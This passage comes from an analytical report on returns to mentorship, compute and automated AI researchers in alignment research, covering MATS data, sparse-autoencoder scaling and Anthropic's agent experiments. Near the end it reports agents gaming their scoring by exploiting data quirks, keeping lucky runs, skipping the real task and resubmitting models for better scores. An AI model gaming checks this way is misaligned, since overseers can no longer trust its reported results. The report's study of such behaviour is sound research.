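The summer 2026 fellows finished in August, so their papers can't yet fill in the table. Results from earlier cohorts are mildly encouraging for the first row. Combining main program and extension, the share of fellows with a paper rose from 65% for winter 2023–24 to 76% and 77% for the next two cohorts, even though the later ones had less time. But the number of safety papers accepted at the main conferences multiplied over the same years, and AI tools made experiments quicker to run, so the share would probably have risen with any number of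 mentors.

MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that mentors' average rating of their fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from summer 2024 to winter 2025–26. Mentors may grade against what they have come to expect. One said that they gave 7s and 8s to people they were excited about and felt bad giving 9s or 10s unless it was obviously justified.

The number of mentors is also a poor measure of the amount of mentoring. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability stream, has worked with about 60 scholars by himself, while a co-mentor on a shared project may only join some of its meetings. If each fellow gets about an hour a week however many mentors there are, mentoring per fellow didn't change between 2023 and 2026, and output per fellow would stay flat even if there were a shortage of mentors. The test needs data on mentoring hours, broken down by the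 mentor's experience.

The number of available mentors depends heavily on how good they have to be. For winter 2024–25, MATS asked advisers to rate possible mentors out of ten, and it chose cut-offs of 5 and 7 partly to reach the 80 scholars it wanted. It still took only 77. SPAR, with its lower bar, went from 46 projects in spring 2025 to more than 130 a year later. So there doesn't seem to be a general shortage of people willing to supervise. Any shortage is of very experienced people with time to spare, and the 2024 MATS alumni said such mentors had helped them most. But about 82% of the same alumni called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant one, against 72% for mentorship.

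Money can also help existing mentors get more done. The median mentor in winter 2023–24 reported getting 10% more done because of MATS's research managers. This is only a self-report, but unlike most of the numbers the programs publish, it estimates the effect of adding one input.

### Careers as the product

Program staff could fairly reply that papers are the wrong thing to count. MATS says its purpose is to solve the "talent pipeline bottleneck" in alignment and security research. About 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and about 10% have co-founded an organisation or research team. Anthropic has hired more than 35% of its fellows. On this view, a fellow's paper is mainly training, and also shows employers what the fellow can do. In MATS's interviews, employers said they learned more from working directly with someone than from credentials, interviews or even publications.

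A cohort of 120 fellows working for twelve weeks provides about 28 researcher-years. If the fellowship also leads each of them to enter the field a year earlier than they otherwise would, it adds another 120 researcher-years, more than four times as much.

Job placements show that researcher time (L), an input to research, may have gone up, but the dispute is about how an increase in L affects output. Someone who thinks the field lacks a key idea could accept every placement figure and still expect no progress.

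Placements may not even raise L. If organisations can supervise only so many juniors, they have a fixed number of junior openings, and a MATS alumnus who fills one takes it from another candidate. The program then contributes only what the alumnus accomplishes beyond what that candidate would have, which could be small. So if MATS is right that supervision is scarce, its placement figures are weaker evidence of its contribution. The supply of juniors is growing fast, with applications to MATS rising from 878 for winter 2024–25 to 2,210 for summer 2026, according to MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*.

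According to Kidd's memo, mentorship should turn newcomers into research leads, who create openings for others. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, is a MATS alumnus who became chief executive of Apollo Research and now mentors for the program. If 10% of alumni, about 50 people, have founded something, their hires might matter more than everything else the program has done. But founders are also the alumni most likely to have entered the field anyway. Measuring the program's effect would require comparing the share of alumni who supervise other researchers five years later with the share among similar people who never took part.

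The field does not use all the researchers the programs train. Over the winter of 2023–24, fellows came to see funding as a larger obstacle and most other obstacles as smaller. One respondent to the 2024 survey had been applying for safety jobs for years, found short-term grants too stressful, and had begun to doubt that they would make a difference.

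## Compute scaling of sparse autoencoders

Interpretability offers a cleaner test of added compute than mentorship programs do, because researchers have trained one kind of tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), at many sizes and recorded how its score changed. Its units are called latents, and researchers hope each represents one recognisable concept.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

For every token (a word or part of a word), a language model passes a long list of numbers, its activations, from layer to layer. Few of these numbers have a clear meaning alone, since the same one may be large for several unrelated topics. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that a model represents more concepts than it has numbers, so it stores them as overlapping patterns. A sparse autoencoder has far more latents than the list has numbers,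 but it can use only a few of them to rebuild the list for any one token. This pushes it to give each pattern its own latent.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the version that OpenAI used:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b, loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is the list of activations, b is a learned offset, and W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights. The encoder, W_enc, gives every latent a score for how strongly its pattern appears in x. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder, W_dec, holds one direction for each latent. It rebuilds x by multiplying each latent's direction by its remaining score and adding the results to b. For example, with four latents, k = 2 and scores of 3.1, 0.4, 2.2 and −1.0, the rebuilt list is 3.1 times the first latent's direction plus 2.2 times the third's,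 plus b.

Training adjusts the weights to shrink the loss, which is the squared distance between the original list and the rebuilt one. Gao and colleagues report this loss as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means the SAE rebuilds the list perfectly, and a score of 1 means it does no better than that guess.

The loss does not reward latents that people can understand. Researchers work out what a latent means after training, usually by reading the texts that activate it. Gao and colleagues found a profanity latent in GPT-2, a small early language model, and when they forced it to negative values, the model produced much less profanity.

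Earlier SAEs used a penalty on activity instead of TopK, and researchers had to tune the penalty's strength until roughly the right number of latents stayed active. With TopK, they set that number, k, directly. This helps anyone measuring returns, because they can change the total number of latents while keeping the number of active ones exactly the same.

### What 3,000 times the compute buys

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, then fitted a formula to the error that remained once training had converged:

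L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Here n is the number of latents and ln is the natural logarithm. With 32 active latents, the formula reduces to about 1.49 × n^−0.163 + 0.20. The first term shrinks as a power of n, and the second is a floor that adding latents cannot lower.

Total training compute grows as about n^1.65, where n is the number of latents. The number of tokens an SAE needs to converge rises roughly as n^0.65, and the compute per token rises roughly as n because the encoder scores every latent even though only 32 are kept. The table applies both rules at k = 32.

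| Latents | Error above the floor | Total error | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.220 | 0.419 | 1 |
| 1 million | 0.157 | 0.356 | 31 |
| 16 million | 0.100 | 0.299 | 3,000 |
| 2.1 billion | 0.045 | 0.244 | 9 million |

Going from 131,000 to 16 million latents cuts the error from about 0.42 to 0.30 and takes roughly 3,000 times the compute. Another 128-fold increase in latents would cut it by only about 0.05 more. One percent more compute lowers the error above the floor by about 0.1%, so doubling the compute lowers it by about 7%. These figures exclude the compute used to produce the activations with GPT-4, which grows only with the number of tokens. The last row is an extrapolation, and Gao and colleagues expect the token rule to fail eventually because each latent would have too few training examples.

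The 16-million row is also an extrapolation. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE of that size on 40 billion tokens, but they ran out of compute before it converged and left it out of the series they fitted. They belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose members complained about a lack of chips. Published papers rarely identify a specific result lost to the shortage, as this one does. The result would have added one more point to a curve whose shape the team already knew.

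Nobody fully understands why the formula needs a floor. Gao and colleagues did not expect to need one, because an SAE with unlimited latents could in principle reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the formula fit much worse without it. They suspect that some of the information in a model's activations has little structure for an SAE to learn. When they trained SAEs on random noise, the exponent on n was only −0.04, compared with about −0.26 on GPT-2's activations.

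Researchers can also lower the error without adding latents by allowing more of them to be active. At 16 million latents, raising k from 32 to 128 reduces the formula's error from 0.30 to 0.23. However, this makes the description of every token longer, and Gao and colleagues found that simple text patterns predicted the latents' behaviour less well as k rose. Within the GPT-4 family, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as latents were added. An agenda that studies the newest models therefore needs more compute to keep the error the same.

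Better training methods also got more out of the same compute. Many latents in large SAEs "die", meaning they stop activating during training. In an earlier SAE by Anthropic researchers, only 12 million of 34 million latents stayed alive, and in Gao and colleagues' tests without countermeasures, up to 90% died. Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a second loss term that reactivates dead latents, which increased compute by only about 10%. In their largest SAE, just 7% of latents died. They also wrote code that skips most of the multiplications by zero, which in theory makes training up to six times more efficient. The 3,000-fold figure therefore reflects returns to compute after researchers had done a good deal of work to raise them.

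*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found a power law with similar exponents in SAEs trained on embeddings of about 425,000 scientific abstracts. Error fell as n to the power −0.12 to −0.18, depending on k.

### How good is 0.30?

An error of 0.30 is hard to interpret as a measure of how much of GPT-4 the SAE has captured. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the SAE's reconstruction and let the rest of the model run as usual. With this change, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

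Gao and colleagues also calculated a more common score, which compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from wiping out the layer entirely. The same SAE scores 98.2% on this measure. They prefer the 10% figure because wiping out a layer damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. The 10% figure covers a single layer, and replacing several layers at once would probably degrade the model more.

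The part of the model that the autoencoder misses may be the part that matters for safety. Much of what GPT-4 gained from the last 90% of its training compute is likely to be subtle knowledge and unusual skills. If a model hid its aims, the signs could easily be in that part, though nobody has shown that they are.

Gao and colleagues did not treat reconstruction as the goal, because an SAE with infinitely many latents and k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly and still be "completely structure-less and uninteresting." They checked whether the SAE had latents matching 61 concepts they expected to find, such as the sentiment of a review, and whether simple text patterns could predict when a latent activates. They also measured how widely the effects of removing a latent spread through the model's predictions. More latents generally improved all of these scores. However, most of the results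 come from GPT-2, and many of the GPT-4 SAEs' activations still had no single clear meaning.

O'Neill and colleagues got a less encouraging result. They asked one language model to label each latent and another to predict from the label which abstracts would activate it. The predictions were better for smaller SAEs, probably because a broad topic is easier to name than a narrow one. But the three SAEs they mostly studied differed in k as well as n, so the number of latents may not be the cause of the difference.

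### Whether extra latents find new features

An SAE could also waste latents even as its error falls. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models how an SAE divides its latents among a network's features, meaning the things the network itself represents.

In the simplest case, every feature is either present or absent, and one latent captures it completely. The SAE then lowers its loss most by giving one latent to each of the most common features, so each added latent captures one more feature, the most common of those not yet captured.

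Some features may take a range of values. For example, a model might represent the time of day as a position on a circle. Four latents can cover the circle roughly, and twenty-four can cover it more finely, each responding to a narrow arc. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on a circle and found that the loss kept falling until dozens of latents had tiled it. If the feature appears often enough, adding another latent to the circle may lower the loss more than adding one for a rare feature that the SAE has missed.

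The model assumes that the i-th most common feature appears with frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with m latents falls as m^−β. These two exponents determine how the latents are divided among features. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, ten times the latents would find only about five times the features.

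Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which only the most common feature could be tiled and all the others were simple. That feature took up nearly all the latents, so a simulated SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

The total loss follows a smooth power law whether an SAE finds new features at a steady rate or mostly tiles old ones, so a curve like the one Gao and colleagues fitted doesn't show which is happening. This matters for safety because the features a developer most wants to find could be rare. For example, features related to deception could be rare because a model might seldom have any reason to deceive.

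Michaud and colleagues doubt that real SAEs are in the bad regime. In their experiments, tiling worked well when the feature was a hollow shape, such as a circle or sphere, on which every point has the same strength. Real features probably vary in strength as well as position, since a text can be a little or very much about something. Once they added that variation, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. They also examined Gemma Scope, an open set of SAEs from Google DeepMind. Latents that tile the same feature should point in nearly the same direction, but few latents pointed in nearly the same direction as another latent.

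They could not settle the matter because nobody knows α or β for a real model. Their estimate of α from Gemma Scope, 0.5 to 0.7, looks doubtful. They based it on latent frequencies that fall with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, but their own formula gives a slope of −(1+α), which would make α negative.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, later found a related kind of tiling in real models. In many models, a few activations are so large that the activation vector varies mostly along one direction. Their SAEs covered that direction with 38 to 106 latents, though one would have been enough. These were only about 1% of the active latents, so little capacity was wasted. The study did not test whether that share grows in larger SAEs.

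### Testing SAEs against simpler methods

A fairly direct way to test whether more compute has improved understanding is to see whether an SAE helps with a task people already want done. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on probing. Each probe answered a yes-or-no question from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence was grammatical. Developers could use probes to watch for harmful requests. If SAE latents really correspond to concepts, a probe that reads latents should need fewer examples and make fewer silly mistakes than one that reads the raw activations.

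Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets and worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model from Google. For each dataset, they picked the SAE latents that differed most between the yes and no examples and trained a probe on them. The rival methods, which included ordinary logistic regression, used the raw activations. They then imagined a practitioner who tries every method and keeps whichever does best on validation data, and compared how well this person did on new data with and without SAE probes among the options.

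With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall than without the option of SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways that should favour good concepts, cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one answer rare, and mislabelling up to half the examples. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. On eight tasks whose test data differed from the training data, they often did worse than logistic regression.

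The SAE had a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the latent's score fell to 0.64. It did not activate on the French phrase at all.

Probes hardly improved as SAE width increased from 16,000 to one million latents, even though, by the rule fitted on GPT-4, this 64-fold increase takes about a thousand times the compute and halves the reconstruction error above its floor.

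Newer SAE architectures did not clearly help either. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. In a forum post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they concluded that reconstruction loss "may not be a great proxy" for the tasks people care about.

The choice of baselines had a large effect on the results. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed baselines, using an SAE probe that combined information from all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same approach, the share of datasets on which their SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell back to 8.7% when they also gave the baselines a sensible way to use all the tokens. A funder who saw only the 19.6% figure would have thought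 much better of SAE probes.

Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that probing is still a proxy for understanding, and even a perfect set of concepts might give a probe only a small advantage. The interpretable latents were also of some use. One seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known dataset had labelled as grammatical. A plain probe could find such errors too, but the single latent did considerably better on the mislabelled examples.

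### Google DeepMind changes its priorities

In April 2024 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind described its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. Within about a year it had changed its priorities. *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, a 2025 post by team members Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, explains the change.

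Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs could detect harmful intent in users' prompts that differed from those in training. Developers need this because attackers rarely repeat themselves. Simple probes on the raw activations did better and needed little compute. Because of this and other work done in parallel, the team decided to put less effort into fundamental SAE research "for the moment." Its list of posts, *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, also includes a notice that it was hiring for applied interpretability research.

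The decision is useful evidence because the team had strong reasons to want SAEs to work, having built Gemma Scope and several new SAE designs. But it based its conclusion mostly on one family of tasks, detecting things in text. The probing study is also not an independent check on that conclusion, because Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both.

The team kept working on SAEs. In 2025 Google released Gemma Scope 2, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* describes as covering every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes SAEs and transcoders, a related tool that imitates what a part of the model computes. The technical paper, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lists among its references, has six authors, all of whom had also signed the post on negative results. A lab can expect low returns from further research on a tool and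 still think the existing tool is worth sharing, since outsiders can then use it without paying for the training.

### Problems with the scores themselves

*SAEBench* (2025) collects several measures of SAE quality besides reconstruction, including how well SAEs separate related concepts. Newer designs improved on the original SAE on some of these measures. The Matryoshka SAE, a hierarchical design, was far better at separating concepts but slightly worse at reconstruction, so choosing designs by reconstruction alone would have ruled it out.

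The replacement scores also have problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tested six of them on an artificial model built with about 16,000 known features, so the researchers could compare each SAE's benchmark score with its true quality. According to Delisle and Tan, this line of work found that several of the scores were noisy or failed to track how many true features an SAE had recovered. Researchers have been choosing between SAE designs based on small differences in these scores, and later work builds on the chosen designs, so some of the apparent progress may be noise.

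Delisle and Tan found that when one direction accounts for nearly all the variation in the activations, an SAE can get a high reconstruction score by rebuilding that direction and little else. Their SAEs for Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variation but left 33% of the variation outside the main direction unexplained. Gao and colleagues rescaled every activation vector to the same length before training, which tends to reduce the problem, so their GPT-4 results are probably less affected.

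The same direction also distorted the choice of which latents to study. Researchers often rank latents by how much the model's performance drops when they remove each one. Delisle and Tan trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random initialization. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents in one SAE had no match in the other, so an explanation built on such latents would reflect the training run more than the model.

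Their remedy was to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back at the end. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents then recurred. At the same sparsity, the error outside the dominant direction fell by 33.9% in Qwen but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. By the GPT-4 exponents, cutting error by a third through width alone would take about 70 times the compute, even if the error had no floor. The comparison is rough because it spans different models and measures, but it shows that an idea that needs almost no extra compute can sometimes replace a large increase in compute.

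### The reply on steering

Probing tests only whether latents help to detect something. Latents can also be used to steer a model, by fixing one at a high value while the model writes so that it brings in the corresponding concept. SAEs can be partly defended on steering, although an earlier benchmark, AxBench, found that even simple baselines steered better.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark was unfair because the latents had bad labels, which a language model had written after looking at texts that activated each latent. They instead matched latents to the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange give their own questions, and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a steering strength for each latent, whereas the original test had used one for all. A language model then rated the steered answers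 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept.

With these changes, SAEs did about as well on several of the forums as LoRA, a low-compute method of retraining a model by adding a small set of weights. They still did worse than prompting the model to mention the concept. The statement in the paper's subtitle that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines" is true only if prompting doesn't count as one.

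The tie with LoRA also needs care, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only topics for which the SAE already had a well-matched latent, whereas the LoRA score comes from the original benchmark's topics. Prompting also scored higher on their topics than on the original ones, which suggests that the new topics were easier. Still, steering nearly matched prompting on including the concept, after being well behind with the old labels, so the labels did account for some of the earlier failure.

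Jørgensen and Hansen don't expect anyone to steer a commercial product this way, and call it a form of "*controlled* damage" to the model. It is useful for research, though. If raising a latent reliably makes a model write about baseball, there is good reason to think the latent represents baseball. Probing tests miss this kind of understanding, and Jørgensen and Hansen gained it without training a new SAE.

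### How each diagnosis explains the episode

The return to compute was small, positive and very predictable when measured by reconstruction error, but close to zero when measured by probing over a 64-fold range of autoencoder widths. Nobody has published a comparable curve for steering. These results can support opposing views about what limits interpretability.

Someone who thinks compute is the limit can point to the SAE that OpenAI could not finish training and to the growing number of latents that larger models need. Most of the negative results also come from models much smaller than GPT-4. Gao and colleagues noticed that some latents in their GPT-4 SAEs responded to the same concept in several languages, which the living-room latent did not. They hoped that better techniques and greater scale would improve the rest. This argument has to assume that the benefits start somewhere above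 a million latents, or only in larger models, because widening SAEs helped so little below that size.

The episode also fits a shortage of researchers willing to check results, more than a shortage of researchers in general. More than a year after SAEs had become popular, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had found them unhelpful on a practical task. Two people led their study, as part of MATS. Jørgensen and Hansen are also a team of two, and for most forums their experiment runs on a single high-end machine in under a day. A few more people doing this work in 2023 might have redirected a lot of compute. But interpretability was growing quickly in those years, and many of the new researchers designed SAE variants that made no clear difference to probing, so adding more people with the same habits would probably have produced more variants.

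The most natural explanation is that an idea is missing. Researchers improved reconstruction because they could measure it, but they still have no agreed definition of the "true" concepts an SAE should find. On this view, both compute and labor went toward the wrong target. The later papers complicate this explanation because small teams took only a year or two to produce two useful ideas, better labels and the removal of one troublesome direction. If the missing insight consists of many ideas of that size, hiring more researchers can produce them. If it is a new account of how models represent concepts, nothing published so far shows that either hiring or larger SAEs would help find it.

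Shared standards may be partly to blame. Until *SAEBench*, most teams judged their SAE designs by reconstruction and sparsity, and a researcher could publish a better score without showing that the SAE was useful for anything. A funder who accepts this explanation would fund strong baselines and tests on planted features before wider SAEs. This work costs little compared with a 3,000-fold increase in compute, but researchers get less credit for it than for a new architecture.

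## Automated researchers as a controlled increase in labor

Gao and colleagues could widen an autoencoder while holding everything else fixed, but a lab can't add researchers that way. A new researcher brings their own ideas, takes up a colleague's time and learns from the project, and the lab can't rerun the year with twice as many people to compare the results.

AI agents remove most of these obstacles. An experimenter can start nine copies of a model on one problem in the same hour, stop them after five days, and run everything again with a single change. The agents also leave complete logs. Wen and colleagues point out that scientists usually publish their final successes and leave out the promising ideas that failed. This makes it hard to work out how much effort a human result took.

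Researchers at Anthropic have published two experiments of this kind. They used agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments, which they call automated alignment researchers (AARs). The second experiment is not an independent check on the first, because Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on both and the agents in both were versions of Anthropic's model Claude.

### Nine agents on one problem

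The April 2026 experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision, a problem OpenAI's Superalignment team introduced in 2023. In this problem, a strong "student" model learns only from the labels of a weaker "teacher" model. Many of those labels are wrong, and the aim is for the student to learn the task without learning the teacher's mistakes.

The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

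If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a PGR of 0 means the student reaches 60%, 0.23 means 64.6%, and 0.97 means 79.4%. A program can calculate PGR reliably, which makes this problem outcome-gradable, unlike most alignment research.

Wen and colleagues used two small open models from Alibaba, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion, so that each training run took under two hours. In the main task, the model predicted which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace, a forum and code store shared with the others, and access to a server that scored its predictions. After five days and 800 hours of combined work,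 their best PGR was 0.97. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. At $250,000 a year, that would pay for less than four weeks of one researcher's time.

The human score is a weak baseline, though. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, and they were tuning existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also started with the humans' code. So the result shows that agents can far outdo a quick attempt to tune known methods, but it can't show how well two good researchers would have done after 800 hours.

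Some of the agents' methods are simple. One trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all of them, and reaches a PGR of 0.68. Another keeps only the examples whose weak labels match how the student internally groups similar texts, and reaches 0.75. Wen and colleagues call this second method alien. They also say that checking the agents' solutions took them far less time than inventing them would have.

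### Reading the curve of progress against hours

Wen and colleagues plot the best PGR so far against cumulative agent-hours, which closely resembles the returns curve a funder wants. PGR rises from the human baseline of 0.23 to 0.97, an average gain of about 0.09 per hundred hours. The curve can't fall because it tracks the best score so far, and it can't rise much above 1, so extra hours must eventually add less than that average. Late in the run, PGR was still rising although the methods had stopped getting more complicated, which suggests that the agents were still improving their ideas and not just adding more techniques.

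The curve measures returns to time more than returns to headcount. Its 800 hours come from nine agents working about 89 hours each. Wen and colleagues say that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of research into hours, but both teams they compared had nine agents. If every experiment took two hours, 89 hours would allow about 44 rounds of trying something and learning from it. Ninety agents would use up the 800 hours in about nine hours each, after four rounds. They might still do well, since they could try far more ideas in each round, but this curve can't show whether they would.

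The researchers did vary how the agents started. In one team, each agent got a different and deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Agents in the other team got no suggestions. According to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's plainer account of the work, the team without suggestions reached almost triple the human baseline, which would be a little under 0.69. With nine short hints, the same number of agents made at least 60% more progress beyond that baseline.

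Without suggestions, the agents soon settled on a few families of methods, such as self-training, where the student learns from its own predictions. To measure this clustering, the researchers sorted every idea into one of eleven families and calculated the Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of agents working in each family. The entropy is 3.2 bits if nine agents work in nine different families and 0 if they all work in one. If six work in one family and the other three each choose their own, it is 1.4 bits. In the production function, λ represents this kind of duplicated effort, and here a small amount of human thought removed much of it. There was only one team of each kind, so some of the difference between the teams could be luck.

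The automated researchers did worse when given more detailed guidance, whether a fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing or a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Both findings come from development runs that Wen and colleagues did not repeat at full scale.

### What happened outside the test

To see whether the methods worked on other tasks, the researchers applied two of the best to judging computer code and answers to mathematics problems. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to change the methods.

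| Method | Chat | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Other method tested | below 0.97 | 0.75 | worse than no method |

Even 0.47 is about twice the human baseline. The method that failed on code relied on the student's untrained guesses, which are much worse for code than for mathematics.

Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical post its PGR was 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of asking the large model for its own judgments was too crude. That is plausible, but a single attempt is weak evidence either way. So far, the measured return on those 800 hours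 is very large on the proxy but indistinguishable from zero on a commercial model.

The agents also gamed the scoring. Some exploited accidental patterns in the data, some kept the luckiest of many runs, and some got the right answers without doing the task. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, about ten over hundreds of hours. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught and chose the chat task for the main run because it was the hardest to cheat on.

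### Ten failures and 28 human researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) moved from one problem to ten, each a known way for models to misbehave, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) or giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a shared literature survey, write a short paper describing a training method, and train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. In all, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

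A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Its overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gets the cube root of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 32%, while an ordinary average would give 43%. If any benchmark doesn't improve, the overall score is zero. The best methods scored from 26% on sycophancy to 96% on reward hacking.

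For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years of experience in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each proposal, and the researchers then carried them out. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures. It scored 67% against 10% on jailbreaks, 26% against 12% on sycophancy, and 82% on deception, where no human proposal exceeded 68%. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average.

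The humans had one attempt and never saw a score, while each team of agents made about 150 attempts in 48 hours and saw every score. At that rate, a team makes roughly twenty attempts in 6.4 hours. Every human proposal scored zero on reward hacking and social bias, which could happen because a single benchmark didn't change or because the model lost some general ability. A second attempt might well have fixed that. Chen and colleagues say they don't regard this as a direct comparison. They print the best human and agent methods for deception side by side, and both train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

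The paper's revised title drops "Reliably" and confines the claim to well-characterized failures. The abstract now calls the human methods "one-shot" and says the agents' methods "largely" preserve general capability, where it used to say they preserve it. Results in an appendix support the weaker claim about capability. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them, and the capability check would usually fail to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

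### The best of 150 noisy scores

A team that tries 150 methods and reports the best score will tend to overstate how good that method is, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that all 150 methods are equally good and that each measured score is the true score plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the 150 scores will be, on average, about 2.6 standard deviations above the true one, so the team would seem to have gained almost 8 points even if it had learned nothing since its first attempt.

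That is the worst case, because when some methods really are better than others, the winner wins partly on merit. If true quality also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation t, the expected overstatement is 2.6 × s² ÷ √(s² + t²). This is 1.8s if quality varies as much as the noise does, and 0.8s if it varies three times as much.

The benchmarks average about 200 test examples each. A model that gets 75% of 200 examples right has a standard error of about 3 points, which is 6 points of the gap it has to close if it started at 50%. Combining three such benchmarks reduces the noise to about 3.5 points and the bias to at most 9. The agents' 57-point lead on jailbreaks is far too large for luck to explain. Their 14-point leads on sycophancy and deception are only a little larger than the maximum bias, and the human side of the comparison had at most seven proposals per failure to choose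 from, each trained three times.

Some agents also tried to benefit from luck. A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had only resubmitted the same model to try for a better score. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard.

Tests that aren't used to choose the winner don't have this bias. For each failure, the researchers withheld one benchmark from the agents, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten. This is much better evidence that the methods work than the headline percentages are.

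### How quickly the returns fall

The August logs give something closer to an elasticity than the April curve does. Averaged over the ten runs, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run. Four times as many methods therefore raised the score by a factor of 1.25, which implies an elasticity of ln 1.25 ÷ ln 4, or about 0.16. Doubling the number of methods from that point would improve the best score by around 12%. Part of the slowdown comes from the setup, because no score can exceed 100% and the agents continued until their results stopped improving. Noise instead raises the estimate, because the best of many noisy scores rises even without progress.

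The researchers also used Petri to audit some of the methods. In Petri, one model plays a difficult user over several turns, and another rates the worst behavior it sees from 1 (safest) to 10.

| Method's rank on the agents' leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile (near the bottom) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
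| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The methods were tested on two failures, deception and prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in the material a model reads in the hope that it will obey them. Nearly all of the safety gain came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard. On deception, the winner did no better than a middling method. If these numbers are typical, much of the agents' later work improved their scores without making the models any safer. The authors don't draw that conclusion, because four methods tested on two failures are too few to distinguish flat returns from slow ones. They suggest that the agents may have already learned all they could from the benchmarks, that such small models may already have been as safe as they could get, or that returns may be steady on a logarithmic scale.

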